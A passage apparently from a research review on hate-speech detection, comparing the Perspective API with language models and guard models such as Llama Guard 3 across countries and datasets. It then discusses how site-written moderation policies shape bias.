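| India | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| United States | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | 8.6% |
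| Kenya | 31.6% | 9.1% |

Perspective's average precision was almost the same on research data from India and the United States, but on random tweets it was more than three times as high for India. Hate was also about three times as common in the random Indian sample (1.7% of tweets, against 0.5% in the American one), which by itself raises average precision.

Another reason may be that hate speech in research datasets has different targets from real hate speech. Across the 12 languages and countries, detection worked better where the two concentrated on the same targets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant effect. Research datasets contain relatively little political hate, which is common in the United States, and the tools missed a disproportionate amount of it in 10 of the 12 samples. Twelve samples are too few to prove this explanation, but it fits Yoder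 and colleagues' finding that classifiers trained on hate against one group do badly on hate against another.

These results cover missed hate and the reliability of flags, but not whether Perspective wrongly flags harmless tweets about Muslims more often than other harmless tweets. The score archive includes this dataset, so someone could find out by adding identity tags to the harmless tweets. The result would be one of the few measurements of identity bias on a random sample of a platform.

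### Language models and guard models

The likely replacements for Perspective are general language models and guard models, which are language models trained to check text against a safety policy. In an early test on random English tweets, Tonneau and colleagues measured an average precision of only 4.6% for Llama 3.1 and 3.5% for Aya 23, compared with 10.1% for Perspective. But those were small models from 2024, and current models are far more capable.

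Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on HateBenchSet, a collection of 7,838 texts written by language models. The F1 score was 89.6 for texts about religion and 78.3 for texts about sexuality. Among narrower groups, it ranged from 92.8 for Christians to 63.5 for straight people. Results differed even more between datasets:

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3, F1 |
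|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | 85.3 |
| HateXplain | 79.9 |
| Davidson | 75.8 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 55.5 |

The 30-point drop from first to last is larger than the gap between any two of the six broad identity categories. F1 depends partly on how much hate a dataset contains, so the model isn't responsible for the whole drop. More importantly, the results by group come only from HateBenchSet. They don't show whether texts about sexuality are also the weak point on Reddit or YouTube, or whether the errors are false positives or missed hate.

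### Who decides what the policy says?

A site can give a language model its own rules, such as "remove posts that demean people for their religion", without collecting thousands of labelled comments, which removes some of the dependence on training data. A drag fan forum can add a rule that allows mock insults between friends, which it could not do with Perspective.

The model still has to interpret the rules, and it learned to interpret language from its training data. Even with identical instructions, most of the models that Törnberg tested judged AAE more harshly than standard English, and the models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested differed in which groups they were strict about. The training data may even reflect some of Perspective's old mistakes, because developers have used its scores to filter the text that models learn from.

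Whoever writes the policy also chooses the definition, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. This can hide bias as well as reduce it. Suppose members of an LGBTQ forum consider 200 posts harmless, 40 of which contain reclaimed slurs. If the owners' policy bans all slurs and the model applies it perfectly, the false positive rate is zero when measured against the policy but 20% when measured against the members' judgement. A better model wouldn't help, because the disagreement comes from the policy.

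Two sites that use the same model with different policies are in effect using different classifiers. To separate the effect of the policies from that of the comments, researchers could apply each site's policy to both sites' comments and compare all the results with the same human labels. They would also need to record the exact prompt and model version. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, offers a model name that always points to the latest version, so a study that uses that name could have the same problem as the studies that relied on Perspective.
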